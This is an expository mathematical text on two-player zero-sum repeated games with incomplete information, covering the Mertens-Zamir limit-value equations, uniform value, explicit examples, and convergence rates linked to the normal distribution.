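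The recursion gives the values but not, in general, the strategies. To continue optimally, Player 1 would need q(j), which depends on the mixed actions that Player 2 chose. According to *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014), the recursion can be used to construct optimal strategies only when information is one-sided. Bernard De Meyer introduced the dual game to construct them for the uninformed player in that case. In the dual game, Player 1 chooses the state and a corresponding amount is subtracted from his payoff. De Meyer and Alexandre Marino later extended the method to two informed players with independent information. For the convergence proof we need only the values, and can let each player reply to a known strategy.

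### What it costs to ignore one's own information

After m stages, let the posteriors be p_m and q_m. Suppose that Player 1 ignores k at the next stage and plays an optimal mixed action of the average table G(p_m, q_m). If Player 2 ignored l as well, the expected payoff would be at least u(p_m, q_m). Player 2 can lower it only by letting the move depend on l, which changes Player 1's belief. The calculation for the one-sided game, with the roles exchanged, gives

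expected payoff at stage m + 1 ≥ u(p_m, q_m) − M·E‖q_{m+1} − q_m‖.

Player 1 thus loses at most M times the movement in the belief about l. Let D(q) = Σ_l √(q^l(1−q^l)), and define D(p) in the same way. By the martingale bound from the one-sided case, the expected changes in q_m over n stages add up to at most √n·D(q), so Player 1's average loss is at most M·D(q)/√n. The proof needs L to be finite here, because D(q) is then at most √(|L|−1). The bound does not depend on the number of actions.

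### Waiting for a better continuation

We do not yet know that v_n converges, so we work with its lower and upper limits, v⁻ and v⁺. These are the smallest and largest values that v_n(p,q) approaches along subsequences of n. For every n, changing p or q changes v_n by at most M times the size of the change. Since K and L are finite, the sets of beliefs are compact, so a finite grid of beliefs represents all the others up to a small error. Therefore, for every ε > 0, there is a single horizon beyond which v_n ≥ v⁻ − ε at all beliefs.

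Let Player 1 reply to a known strategy of Player 2 as follows. As long as u(p, q_m) ≥ v⁻(p, q_m), Player 1 ignores k and plays optimally in the average table G(p, q_m). Once v⁻ exceeds u, Player 1 switches to an optimal strategy for the remaining stages. If the switch happens after T stages, the remaining game has n − T stages and starts at (p, q_T). The first belief is still p because Player 1 has revealed nothing about k.

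Each stage before the switch yields at least u(p, q_m) minus the loss from the movement in Player 1's belief, and u(p, q_m) = max(u, v⁻)(p, q_m). The stages after the switch yield an average of v_{n−T}(p, q_T). If many stages remain, this average is at least v⁻(p, q_T) − ε, and v⁻(p, q_T) = max(u, v⁻)(p, q_T). If few remain, they hardly affect the average over all n stages.

Up to an error that vanishes as n grows, Player 1 therefore gets the average of max(u, v⁻) over the beliefs that Player 2's moves produce, with the belief frozen at q_T from the switch onwards. At every stage these beliefs average to q, so by Jensen's inequality the expectation of max(u, v⁻) is at least Vex_q max(u, v⁻)(p,q). Since this holds for every strategy of Player 2,

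v⁻ ≥ Vex_q max(u, v⁻).

Exchanging the players gives the corresponding inequality for the upper limit,

v⁺ ≤ Cav_p min(u, v⁺).

Here Player 2 ignores l until the continuation is worth less than u, and then switches.

These inequalities are half of the two equations, but they concern two functions that might differ. To connect them we need the effect of splitting on v_n. Player 1 can split p and then play an optimal n-stage strategy at the new belief, so v_n is again concave in p. By the same argument for Player 2, v_n is convex in q. The upper limit of a sequence of convex functions is convex, so v⁺ is convex in q. It also lies on or below Cav_p min(u, v⁺), and Vex_q of a function is the largest function below it that is convex in q. Hence

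v⁺ ≤ Vex_q Cav_p min(u, v⁺).

### Securing a function by repeated splitting

The inequality for v⁺ is useful because Player 1 can secure any continuous function f that satisfies f ≤ Vex_q Cav_p min(u, f). For every n,

v_n(p,q) ≥ f(p,q) − M·D(q)/√n.

To see this, write h = Cav_p min(u, f), so that f ≤ Vex_q h. Player 1 again replies to a known strategy of Player 2, but now splits the belief about k before every stage. If the beliefs after m stages are (p_m, q_m), Player 1 splits p_m into beliefs p_{m+1} for which the average of min(u, f)(p_{m+1}, q_m) equals h(p_m, q_m). Since K is finite, at most |K| new beliefs are needed. Player 1 draws one of them privately and plays an optimal mixed action of the average table G(p_{m+1}, q_m).

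Because min(u, f) is at most u and also at most f, this splitting guarantees two things:

E u(p_{m+1}, q_m) ≥ h(p_m, q_m) and E f(p_{m+1}, q_m) ≥ h(p_m, q_m).

The inequality for u implies that the current stage's expected payoff is at least h(p_m, q_m) minus M times the expected change in q_m.

The inequality for f ensures that Player 1 will be in an equally good position at the next stage. Player 2's move changes q_m to q_{m+1}, and the new belief averages to the old one. Since f ≤ Vex_q h and Vex_q h is convex in q,

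f(p_{m+1}, q_m) ≤ Vex_q h(p_{m+1}, q_m) ≤ E[Vex_q h(p_{m+1}, q_{m+1})] ≤ E[h(p_{m+1}, q_{m+1})].

Hence the expected value of h never falls from one stage to the next, and it starts at h(p,q), which is at least f(p,q). Player 1's expected payoff at each stage is therefore at least f(p,q) minus M times the expected change in the belief about l. Averaging over the n stages gives the bound.

In this argument, p_m is the belief of an observer who sees Player 1's private draws as well as the moves. Player 2 may know less, but this does not affect Player 1's guarantee, because the action Player 1 chooses after each draw is good against every column, whatever Player 2 has inferred.

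We can again exchange the players' roles to show that, for every continuous f with f ≥ Cav_p Vex_q max(u, f), Player 2 can ensure that v_n(p,q) ≤ f(p,q) + M·D(p)/√n.

### Convergence, uniqueness and the error

The function v⁺ satisfies the condition on f, and it is continuous because each v_n changes by at most M times the change in beliefs. Player 1 can therefore secure v⁺, so v_n ≥ v⁺ − M·D(q)/√n for every n. Letting n go to infinity gives v⁻ ≥ v⁺. The lower limit v⁻ cannot exceed the upper limit v⁺, so the two are equal and v_n converges.

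Let v be the limit. We already have v ≥ Vex_q max(u, v) and v ≤ Cav_p min(u, v). Since v is convex in q and v ≤ max(u, v), we also have v ≤ Vex_q max(u, v). Similarly, v is concave in p and v ≥ min(u, v), so v ≥ Cav_p min(u, v). Hence v = Vex_q max(u, v) = Cav_p min(u, v).

Now let w be any continuous solution of the two equations. The Vex equation makes w convex in q, so the Cav equation gives w ≤ Vex_q Cav_p min(u, w). Player 1 can therefore secure w up to an error of order 1/√n, which implies v ≥ w. Player 2 can hold the payoff to w up to an error of the same order, which implies v ≤ w. Hence w = v, and the solution is unique.

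Applying the two guarantees to v itself gives the bound on the error term:

−M·D(q)/√n ≤ v_n(p,q) − v(p,q) ≤ M·D(p)/√n.

The absolute error is at most M/√n times the larger of √(|K|−1) and √(|L|−1). The bound on how far v_n can fall below its limit depends only on Player 2's private information, and the bound on how far it can rise above depends only on Player 1's. If Player 2 has no private information, then D(q) = 0 and v_n is never below Cav u, as shown earlier. If there are many states, we can use Neyman's entropy bound on the movement of beliefs to replace D(p) with √(2H(p)) and D(q) with √(2H(q)).

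The same method works when stage m has weight θ_m and the weights add up to 1. Player 1's guarantee at each stage is unchanged, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the weighted sum of belief changes by √(Σθ_m²) times D(q). The factor √(Σθ_m²) is 1/√n for equal weights and √(λ/(2−λ)) for the discounted game, so v_λ is within order √λ of its limit. Since Σθ_m² is at most the largest weight, the value converges to v whenever that weight tends to 0. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) credits this general version to Pierre Cardaliaguet, Laraki and Sorin for independent information and to Miquel Oliu-Barton for correlated information. Renault also cites work by Neyman and Sorin on games of random length, in which the theorem still holds if the players have the same information about when the game will end.

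Rosenberg and Sorin contrast such proofs, which rely on explicit constructions, with their own, which derives the limit from properties of the one-stage operator.

### Computing the solution

Nothing in the two equations requires u to be the value of an average table. They have exactly one continuous solution for every continuous function u of p and q. The reason is that values of average tables can approximate every such function as closely as one likes, a fact that Renault states without proof. It follows from a few simple constructions:

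- Playing two games side by side and adding the payoffs adds their values.
- Exchanging the players' roles and changing the sign of every payoff turns u into −u.
- If Player 1 chooses which of two games to play while Player 2 commits to a column in each, the value is the larger of the two.
- Tables with a single entry can produce the functions p^k and q^l, as well as all constants.

By the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, functions built in these ways come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a compact set.

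It remains to show that a small change in u causes only a small change in v. If u ≤ u′ everywhere, the solution v for u also satisfies v ≤ Vex_q Cav_p min(u′, v). Player 1 can therefore secure v in the game with u′, so the limit value of that game is at least v. Adding a constant to u adds the same constant to v, so if two functions u differ by at most d, their solutions also differ by at most d. Therefore, as tables approximate a given u more closely, their limit values converge to a solution of the two equations for u.

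This extra generality helps when the game without revelation is itself dynamic. In *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), the private states k and l change from stage to stage, following independent Markov chains. The limit value exists, and the same two equations determine it. Here u is the limit value of an auxiliary game in which neither player may reveal anything about the long-run behaviour of their own chain, rather than the value of an average table.

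The solution can be computed by repeating the two operations. Start from the constants a_0 = −M and b_0 = M, and define

a_{j+1} = Cav_p Vex_q max(u, a_j) and b_{j+1} = Vex_q Cav_p min(u, b_j).

The functions a_j increase with j and the functions b_j decrease. Since v = Cav_p Vex_q max(u, v), induction shows that a_j ≤ v, and similarly b_j ≥ v. On sets of probability distributions, Cav and Vex do not make a function steeper, so the a_j converge uniformly to a continuous function a, which satisfies a = Cav_p Vex_q max(u, a). The guarantee for Player 2 implies v ≤ a, so a = v. By the same argument, the b_j converge to v from above. At any step, the gap between b_j and a_j bounds the distance of each from v.

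The first step gives a_1 = Cav_p Vex_q u and b_1 = Vex_q Cav_p u, so the limit value lies between these two functions. If they coincide, they equal the limit value. Otherwise, further steps correspond to further rounds of revelation. To obtain a_1 in a long game, Player 1 splits p once and then reveals nothing more. To obtain a_2, Player 1 splits p, reveals nothing more while u is at least a_1, and switches to the plan for a_1 when Player 2's revelations make that plan worth more than u. In general, a_j is what Player 1 can secure in the limit with at most j splittings when replying to a known strategy.

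### Correlated information

The players' private information need not be independent. Two companies bidding for an oil field may each have a geological survey, and a favourable survey makes it more likely that the competitor's is favourable too. Let π(k,l) be the joint probability of the two pieces of information. If Player 1 plays row i with probability x^k(i) in state k, the new probability of (k, l) after row i is proportional to

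π(k,l)·x^k(i).

The factor x^k(i) depends only on k, so Player 1's moves can change the distribution of k but not the probability of each l given k. Similarly, Player 2's moves can change the distribution of l but not the probability of each k given l.

Extending the theorem requires restricting the two operations to the beliefs that each player can produce. Cav now ranges over changes in the distribution of k with the conditional distribution of l given k fixed, and Vex over changes in the distribution of l with the conditional distribution of k given l fixed. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* and Renault both state that the limit value is again the unique solution of the two equations, where u is the value of the average table Σ π(k,l)·G^{kl}. Renault's version allows any finite set of states, with each player observing which cell of a private partition contains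 the true state.

### When the players do not see each other's moves

Mertens (1971), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, extended the theorem to games in which, after each stage, each player receives a signal that may give only partial information about the actions. Renault describes the case in which these signals depend on the actions but not directly on the state.

As in the one-sided game with signals, Player 1 may now use any plan in the non-revealing game that gives Player 2's signals the same distribution in every possible state k, whichever column Player 2 plays. Player 2's plans must meet the corresponding condition for l. The two equations determine the limit as before, with u now the value of this game.

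The error term can be larger, because a player may have to give up some payoff to find out what the opponent is doing. Suppose Player 2 can detect a certain use of Player 1's information only by playing one particular column, which is otherwise a poor choice. Playing it with probability ε at every stage lowers Player 2's payoff by order ε per stage. If Player 1's plan differs from the nearest non-revealing one by δ, the column reveals this difference with probability ε, so the expected squared change in Player 2's belief is at least of order ε·δ². The sum of these expected squared changes is bounded however long the game is, so the average of δ over n stages is at most of order 1/√(εn). Player 2 thus loses about ε + 1/√(εn) per stage. This loss is smallest when ε is about n^(−1/3), and it is then also of order n^(−1/3). Renault reports this order as the best possible for the whole class,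 compared with n^(−1/2) when the players see all moves.

The estimate also depends on the action and signal sets being finite. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities then define the non-revealing plans, so a plan that barely changes the distribution of the signals is close to one that does not change it at all. Without this property, Player 1 might gain substantially from information while revealing almost none of it.

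Mertens and Zamir (1980), in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*, describe the class covered by the two 1971 results as much larger than the one Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had treated, but this class does not include every way signals can depend on the state. Sorin distinguishes games with a recursive structure, where one can condition on what is common knowledge and summarize the past by state variables such as the posteriors, from games without one. In games without a recursive structure, the set of state variables would have to grow at every stage, and researchers have instead constructed an auxiliary game that the players play only once. Renault gives an example in which both players receive the same signal after each stage, which either reveals the state completely or contains no information. The values v_n of these games converge even without a recursion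 on posteriors.

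## The limit value and the value of the infinitely repeated game

The Mertens-Zamir theorem gives what each player can secure in a long game when both know its length. A player who knows only that the game will be long needs a single strategy that does well at every large n. The amounts such strategies secure define the value of the infinitely repeated game and may differ from the limit of v_n.

### Guaranteeing and defending an amount

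Player 1 can guarantee an amount w if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy σ and a number N such that, by using σ, Player 1 earns an expected average payoff of at least w − ε over the first n stages for every n ≥ N and every strategy of Player 2. Player 2 can defend w if, for every ε > 0 and every strategy σ of Player 1, there are a reply τ and a number N such that Player 1's expected average payoff over the first n stages is at most w + ε for every n ≥ N. The reply may depend on σ but not on n.

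Laraki and Sorin define the uniform maxmin as the amount that Player 1 can guarantee and Player 2 can defend. The uniform minmax is the amount that Player 2 can guarantee and Player 1 can defend. If the two are equal, their common value is the uniform value.

A strategy that guarantees w is available in every n-stage game with n ≥ N, so v_n ≥ w − ε for all those n. The same argument for Player 2 gives

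maxmin ≤ lim inf v_n ≤ lim sup v_n ≤ minmax.

If a uniform value exists, the outer terms are equal and v_n converges to that value. The discounted values also converge to it. Neyman observes that any evaluation with non-increasing weights θ_1 ≥ θ_2 ≥ … is a mixture of n-stage averages, with weight n(θ_n − θ_{n+1}) on horizon n. Horizons shorter than N have a total weight of at most N·θ_1, which tends to 0 as the players become more patient.

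### One informed player: a single strategy for every length

When only Player 1 is informed, the uniform value exists and equals Cav u(p). Player 1 can guarantee this value because his splitting strategy does not depend on n. Player 2 cannot compute the posterior without knowing how Player 1 plays, so he needs a strategy that does not use it. He can construct one using David Blackwell's theory of games with vector payoffs, as Renault explains.

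Let ℓ^k be numbers, one for each state k, that describe a plane touching the graph of Cav u from above at p, so Σ p^k·ℓ^k = Cav u(p) and Σ r^k·ℓ^k ≥ u(r) at every belief r. Player 2 tries to keep the average payoff in each state k at or below ℓ^k. He sees all the moves, so he can compute the average payoff they would have given so far in each state. He takes the amounts by which these averages exceed ℓ^k, divides them by their sum to get a probability distribution r, and plays an optimal mixed action of the average table G(r). If no average exceeds its ℓ^k, he may play anything.

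Weighted by r, the expected payoffs of the next stage are at most u(r), and hence at most Σ r^k·ℓ^k. On average, the new stage therefore does not push the payoffs further in the direction of the excess. Let d_n be the Euclidean length of the vector of excesses after n stages, and let R bound the length of the vector of payoffs that a pair of moves yields across the states. Then

(n+1)²·E[d_{n+1}²] ≤ n²·E[d_n²] + 4R².

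Adding these inequalities gives E[d_n²] ≤ 4R²/n, so the expected excess is at most 2R/√n. Player 1's expected average payoff is therefore at most Cav u(p) + 2R/√n for every n, whatever strategy Player 1 uses.

### Two informed players: two different bounds

With independent private information on both sides, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns showed that

maxmin = Cav_p Vex_q u and minmax = Vex_q Cav_p u.

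A uniform value exists at a prior (p,q) exactly when these two numbers coincide there.

To guarantee Cav_p Vex_q u, Player 1 splits p once and then ignores k. At the new belief p′, the players face the tables Σ p′^k·G^{kl}, one for each l, and only Player 2 knows l. This is a one-sided game with the roles exchanged, so Blackwell's strategy guarantees Vex_q u(p′,q) to Player 1. With the best splitting of p, Player 1 guarantees Cav_p Vex_q u(p,q).

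To defend this amount, Player 2 starts by drawing out Player 1's information. The total of the expected squared changes in the belief about k is bounded, however Player 2 plays. Ignoring l, Player 2 chooses moves that bring this total close to its maximum against Player 1's given strategy. After some stage N, almost no information is left to draw out, so the belief stays near p_N whatever Player 2 does next. Player 2 has revealed nothing about l, so he can then split q in the best way for p_N and play optimally in the resulting average table. This holds the later payoffs to about Vex_q u(p_N,q). Since p_N averages to p, the expected payoff after stage N is at most about Cav_p Vex_q u(p,q). The first N stages carry a vanishing share of the weight, so approximately the same bound holds for the whole game.

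The number N depends on Player 1's strategy. If Player 1 knows n, he can choose a strategy that depends on n and withhold some information until late in the game. Player 2 may then never reach a long final phase in which the belief about k stays constant, so lim v_n can exceed the maxmin. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, it can be less than the minmax. In 1980, Mertens and Zamir extended the formulas for the two bounds to the larger class of games with signals for which Mertens had proved that v_n converges.

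When both sides have private information, the asymptotic value exists, as Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971, but the uniform value may not. The introduction to *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* mistakenly credits them with proving that the asymptotic value need not exist.

### A limit strictly between the bounds

The first of three examples in Mertens and Zamir's 1971 paper has a limit value but no uniform value. In the second, the limit also differs from both bounds at almost every prior. Renault gives the payoff tables of a game with this property. In that game, Player 1's state is a with probability p and a′ otherwise, and Player 2's state is b with probability q and b′ otherwise.

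| States | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 in every column | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| a and b′ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 in every column |
| a′ and b | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 in every column |
| a′ and b′ | 0 in every column | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

The average table has top row (p−q)·(1, −1, 1, −1) and bottom row (1−p−q)·(1, −1, −1, 1). The four columns contain every combination of signs, so whichever mixture of rows Player 1 uses, some column makes both terms negative. Player 1 does best to play the row with the smaller numbers, and

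u(p,q) = −min(|p−q|, |1−p−q|).

At p = q = 1/2 this is 0. Each player wants to be the last to reveal something. If Player 1 has to commit first and reveals nothing, Player 2 can reveal l completely and bring the average down to −1/2. Player 1 does best by splitting 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4, after which Player 2 can hold him to −1/4. If Player 2 has to commit first, Player 1 can answer any belief q by splitting p into q and 1−q, where u = 0. The maxmin is therefore −1/4 and the minmax is 0, so there is no uniform value.

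The two Mertens-Zamir equations determine the limit v. The function u does not change if p is replaced by 1−p or q by 1−q, and v has the same symmetry, so we only need to consider p and q up to 1/2, where u = −|p−q|. Where v < u, Player 2 must split q, so v is linear in q. Where v > u, Player 1 must split p, so v is linear in p.

At q = 0 only Player 1 has private information, so v(p,0) = Cav_p u(p,0) = 0, which is above u = −p. On the diagonal p = q, where u = 0, v is negative because the minmax there is −q(1−2p). So v must equal u on a curve p = f(q) between these two lines, with f(q) > q.

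For p between f(q) and 1−f(q), v exceeds u and is linear in p. By symmetry it must be constant there, and it equals its value on the curve, q − f(q). For p below f(q), v is less than u and linear in q. Suppose for now that this linear piece runs from the curve to the line q = 1/2 and that v = u = p − 1/2 on that line. With p = f(q), its slope is

(2f(q) − q − 1/2)/(1/2 − q).

The two pieces must join without a kink. A kink along a slanting curve is either a ridge in every direction that crosses it or a valley in every such direction. Since v is concave in p it can have no valley, and since it is convex in q it can have no ridge. The slopes in q on the two sides are therefore equal:

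1 − f′(q) = (2f(q) − q − 1/2)/(1/2 − q), or f′(q) = 2(1−2f(q))/(1−2q).

At q = 0, the value v = 0 equals u only at p = 0, so f(0) = 0. The solution is 1 − 2f = (1−2q)², which gives

p = 2q(1−q).

On this part of the curve the common slope is 4q − 1. For fixed p, v is convex in q and symmetric around 1/2, so it cannot increase before q = 1/2. The formula therefore applies only up to q = 1/4, where p = 3/8. From there on, the linear piece crosses the line q = 1/2 and ends at the mirror image of its starting point. By symmetry it is flat, so 1 − f′ = 0 and

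p = 1/8 + q,

until the curve reaches p = 1/2 at q = 3/8. Throughout the central region, with p between 3/8 and 5/8 and q between 1/4 and 3/4, v = −1/8.

The function built in this way is concave in p, convex in q and solves both equations. The equations have only one continuous solution, so this function is the limit of v_n.

| Prior (p, q) | u | Maxmin | lim v_n | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
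| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | −0.250 | −0.125 | 0 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 0 | −0.250 | −0.146 | −0.125 |
| (1/2, 1/8) | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.094 | 0 |
| (1/4, 1/2) | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |

The limit lies strictly between the bounds except on the edges of the square of priors and on parts of the line q = 1/2. The last row shows one of the exceptional priors at which a uniform value exists.

### Finite tables with a transcendental limit

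In the third example, the curve on which v = u is transcendental even though finitely many numbers describe the game. The following game shows how this can happen. Let k be −1 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and let l be −1 with probability q and 1 otherwise. As before, Player 1 knows only k and Player 2 only l. At each stage, Player 1 chooses whether to receive kl or −kl, and Player 2 adds one of the four amounts k, −k, l and −l. Every payoff is −2, 0 or 2. With P = |1−2p| and Q = |1−2q|, the value of the average table is

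u = PQ − max(P, Q).

The method of the previous example applies with few changes. Again take p and q up to 1/2. On the relevant side, u = −Q(1−P), and this is also the constant value of v beyond the curve. At Q = 0, v = u = −P. Treat P as a function of Q along the curve. Matching the slopes in Q gives

−1 + P + Q·P′ = −1 + P + P/Q, or P′ = P/Q².

Since P = 1 at Q = 1, the solution is P = e^(1−1/Q). In terms of the priors,

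1 − 2p = exp(−2q/(1−2q)).

The exponential part ends where the slope reaches 0, at P ≈ 0.318 and Q ≈ 0.466. After that, Q(1−P) stays constant along the curve. Around the centre, v is constant at −0.318, which lies between the maxmin of −1/2 and the minmax of −1/4.

At the uniform prior, the payoff matrix over the players' complete plans for the n-stage game has only rational entries, so every v_n is rational. These values converge to −1/(1+x), where x ≈ 2.146 solves 1 + x = e^(x−1). If x were algebraic, 1 + x would be algebraic too, but e^(x−1) would be transcendental by Lindemann's theorem, since x − 1 is non-zero. Therefore x is transcendental, and so is the limit.

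### Which number solves a long game?

Mertens and Zamir preferred lim v_n as the solution of a long game. It exists at every prior and is close to what both players can secure in any long game of known length. However, good play may depend heavily on the exact length, an objection that Laraki and Sorin trace to a 1973 paper by Zamir. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* credits M. Heuer with constructing asymptotically optimal strategies for these games. But wherever lim v_n exceeds the maxmin, Player 1's strategies must change with n, because no single strategy guarantees more than the maxmin.

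According to *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Aumann and Maschler defended the infinitely repeated game as a model of a finite game whose length the players either do not know or find too cumbersome to take into account. A uniform value then justifies rules of thumb, which are strategies that are nearly optimal in every long game.

If the length is uncertain but both players have the same information about it, the values still converge to lim v_n as the expected length grows. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, proved that a uniform value w remains the limit even if the players' information differs. Suppose that a strategy σ guarantees Player 1 at least w − ε per stage in every game of at least T stages. This guarantee holds whatever Player 2 knows about the length. Games shorter than T can reduce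 the expected total by at most a constant times T, which is negligible once the expected length is large. Player 1 therefore secures nearly w, and the same argument applies to Player 2.

When a repeated game has no uniform value, the value of a long finite version can depend on what the players know about its length. Neyman proved in *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with incomplete information* (2012) that every number between the maxmin and the minmax is the value of some long finite version in which the players have different information about the length.

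The maxmin can arise when only Player 2 knows the length of the game. Suppose that there are many possible lengths N_1, N_2, …, N_r, each much greater than the one before and all equally likely, and that the payoff is the average over the actual length. Player 1 doesn't know which length applies, so he has to use the same strategy for all of them. The total squared movement in the belief about k is bounded, so most of the intervals between successive lengths contain very little movement, even if Player 2 tries to draw out as much information as possible. If the game ends at N_i and there is little movement between N_{i−1} and N_i, Player 2 can draw out information until stage N_{i−1} and then split q, as in the defence of the maxmin. This keeps Player 1's payoff close to Cav_p Vex_q u, an amount that Player 1 can guarantee.

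If only Player 1 learns the length, the value is close to the minmax instead. If a public lottery decides which player learns it, the value can be anywhere in between. In the second example at the uniform prior, such games can have any value from about −1/4 to about 0, whereas every long game of known length has a value of about −1/8.

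## How fast the values converge when information is hidden

The limit of v_n is often much easier to find than v_n. With one informed player, the limit is Cav u, which requires only the values of one-stage games, while v_n for n = 10,000 requires 10,000 rounds of a recursion on functions of the belief. With a bound on the error term, the limit can be used to estimate v_n. In some games, the error term is the quantity of interest. If u is 0 at every belief, the players are evenly matched apart from the information, and the limit value is 0. Sandomirskiy therefore interprets the total n·v_n as what the information is worth to Player 1 in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2016).

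When both players see all moves, the value of the n-stage game differs from its limit by at most order 1/√n. Shmuel Zamir proved in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* (1971) that the difference is of this order in some games, but only of order (log n)/n or 1/n in others.

### An advantage the size of sampling noise

In Zamir's slow game, Player 1 knows which of two payoff tables applies. The rows are (3, −1) and (−3, 1) in state a, and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) in state b. If state a has probability p, the average table has rows (2+p, p−2) and (−2−p, 2−p). Each row is the negative of the other, so Player 1 gets 0 by choosing between them with a fair coin. Player 2 can hold him to 0 by playing Left with probability (2−p)/4. So u = 0 at every belief, and v_n converges to 0.

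To use his information, Player 1 can choose a number z between 0 and min(p, 1−p) and play Top with probability

1/2 + z/(2p) in state a and 1/2 − z/(2(1−p)) in state b.

Each row still has overall probability 1/2. The expected payoff is 3z − 2z = z if Player 2 plays Left and −z + 2z = z if Player 2 plays Right. The posterior moves to p + z after Top and to p − z after Bottom, so Player 1's expected payoff equals the size of the change in belief.

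With a single stage, the best choice is z = min(p, 1−p). Player 2 can hold the payoff to p by playing Left with probability 1/2, and to 1−p by playing Left with probability 1/4, so v_1(p) = min(p, 1−p). With more stages, the recursion on posteriors gives

(n+1)·v_{n+1}(p) ≥ z + (n/2)·[v_n(p+z) + v_n(p−z)].

Zamir's lower bound, v_n(p) ≥ p(1−p)/√n, follows by induction. Write c = p(1−p). The bound holds for n = 1 because min(p, 1−p) ≥ c. If it holds for n, then

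(n+1)·v_{n+1}(p) ≥ z + √n·(c − z²).

Take z = c/√(n+1). Since c ≤ 1/4, the right-hand side exceeds √n·c by at least (3/4)·c/√(n+1). The induction step only requires it to exceed √n·c by at least c/(√(n+1) + √n), which is at most 0.59·c/√(n+1).

This rate reflects how hard it is to detect a small bias in Player 1's play. If Player 1 chose Top with probability 1/2 at every stage, the frequency of Top over n stages would typically differ from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n). A bias of this size that depends on the state gives Player 1 a gain of order 1/√n per stage, and Player 2 cannot reliably distinguish it from chance before the game ends. A much larger bias would soon reveal the state.

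### Where the normal density comes from

Mertens and Zamir (1976), in *The normal distribution and repeated games*, found the exact constant. Let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density, and let x_p be the p-quantile, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. In Zamir's game,

√n·v_n(p) → φ(x_p).

At p = 1/2 the limit is φ(0) ≈ 0.399, so v_n is about 0.004 for n = 10,000.

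A heuristic calculation turns the recursion into a differential equation. Suppose that n·v_n(p) is close to √n·ψ(p) for some smooth function ψ. One more stage raises this total by about ψ/(2√n). According to the recursion, the increase is also the maximum over z of z + √n·ψ″·z²/2. The maximum is at z = −1/(√n·ψ″) and equals −1/(2√n·ψ″). Setting the two expressions equal gives

ψ·ψ″ = −1, with ψ(0) = ψ(1) = 0.

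The function φ(x_p) solves this equation, since its first derivative in p is −x_p and its second is −1/φ(x_p). With n stages left, Player 1 should therefore move the belief by about φ(x_p)/√n. De Meyer (1993), in *Repeated Games and the Central Limit Theorem*, recalls that he had earlier extended this kind of argument to a class of games and proved that a solution of the differential equation with suitable boundary conditions must be the limit. But the calculation does not explain why a normal density appears in a game with no normal variable.

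One explanation uses only the movement of beliefs. If Player 2 plays Left with probability (2−p_m)/4 when the posterior is p_m, Player 1's expected payoff at that stage is at most E|p_{m+1} − p_m|. So n·v_n(p) is at most the largest expected total movement, over n steps, of a martingale that starts at p and stays between 0 and 1. *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale* (Mertens and Zamir, 1977) proves that this maximum, divided by √n, also tends to φ(x_p).

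De Meyer later derived this theorem from the central limit theorem in *The Maximal Variation of a Bounded Martingale and the Central Limit Theorem*. We can see the connection by writing each absolute change as the change times its sign. Since the change has mean zero given the past, we can subtract from the sign its own conditional mean without affecting the expected product. Let T_n be the sum of these corrected signs. The expected total movement is then

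Σ E|p_{m+1} − p_m| = E[p_n·T_n].

Each term of T_n has mean zero and variance at most 1 given the past. We can add independent noise to bring the variance up to 1, which leaves E[p_n·T_n] unchanged. By a central limit theorem for martingales, T_n/√n is then approximately a standard normal variable Z. We now maximize E[p_n·Z] over all p_n that lie between 0 and 1 and have mean p. The maximum is φ(x_p), reached by setting p_n = 1 on the highest values of Z, which have total probability p, and p_n = 0 otherwise.

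### The dual game and a random walk

De Meyer's *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* reaches the normal density from Player 2's side, using the dual game described earlier. In Zamir's game, let Player 1 choose the state himself and pay a fee x if he chooses a. Let D_n(x) be the total value of this dual game over n stages. Since n·v_n is concave in p, we can recover it from D_n:

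D_n(x) = max over p of {n·v_n(p) − x·p} and n·v_n(p) = min over x of {D_n(x) + x·p}.

Suppose that Player 2 plays Left with probability t at the first stage. Top earns 4t−1 in state a and 4t−2 in state b. Bottom earns the negatives of these amounts. After Top, Player 1 has thus gained 4t−2 in either state and one unit more in state a, which has the same effect as lowering the fee by 1. After Bottom, he has gained 2−4t in either state and the fee has in effect risen by 1. Player 2 can choose t so that both rows lead to the same total, and Player 1 can secure this total by tossing a fair coin for the row. Therefore

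D_{n+1}(x) = ½·[D_n(x−1) + D_n(x+1)].

With no stages left, Player 1 chooses state a only if the fee is negative, so D_0(x) = max(0, −x). The fee thus performs a random walk. If S_n is the sum of n independent steps of +1 or −1 with equal probability, then D_n(x) = E[max(0, S_n − x)] and

n·v_n(p) = min over x of {x·p + E[max(0, S_n − x)]}.

This formula is exact for every n. At p = 1/2 it gives v_n = E|S_n|/(2n), so v_1 = 1/2, v_2 = 1/4 and v_100 ≈ 0.0398. The normal approximation for n = 100 is 0.0399. By the central limit theorem, S_n/√n tends to a standard normal variable, and the minimum divided by √n tends to φ(x_p).

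The random walk also yields an optimal plan for Player 1. Suppose n is odd and the states are equally likely. In state a, he picks at random a sequence of n rows with more Tops than Bottoms, and in state b, he picks at random one with more Bottoms than Tops. To someone who does not know the state, the rows look like tosses of a fair coin. The surplus of one row over the other is typically of order √n, and so is Player 1's total gain.

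Some other games behave like Zamir's. In *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, Mertens and Zamir (1995) proved that in every game with two states and 2×2 tables, the term of order 1/√n is K(p) times an appropriately scaled normal density at its p-quantile. Depending on the game, K(p) is zero or has the form |α + βp|, with α and β constant.

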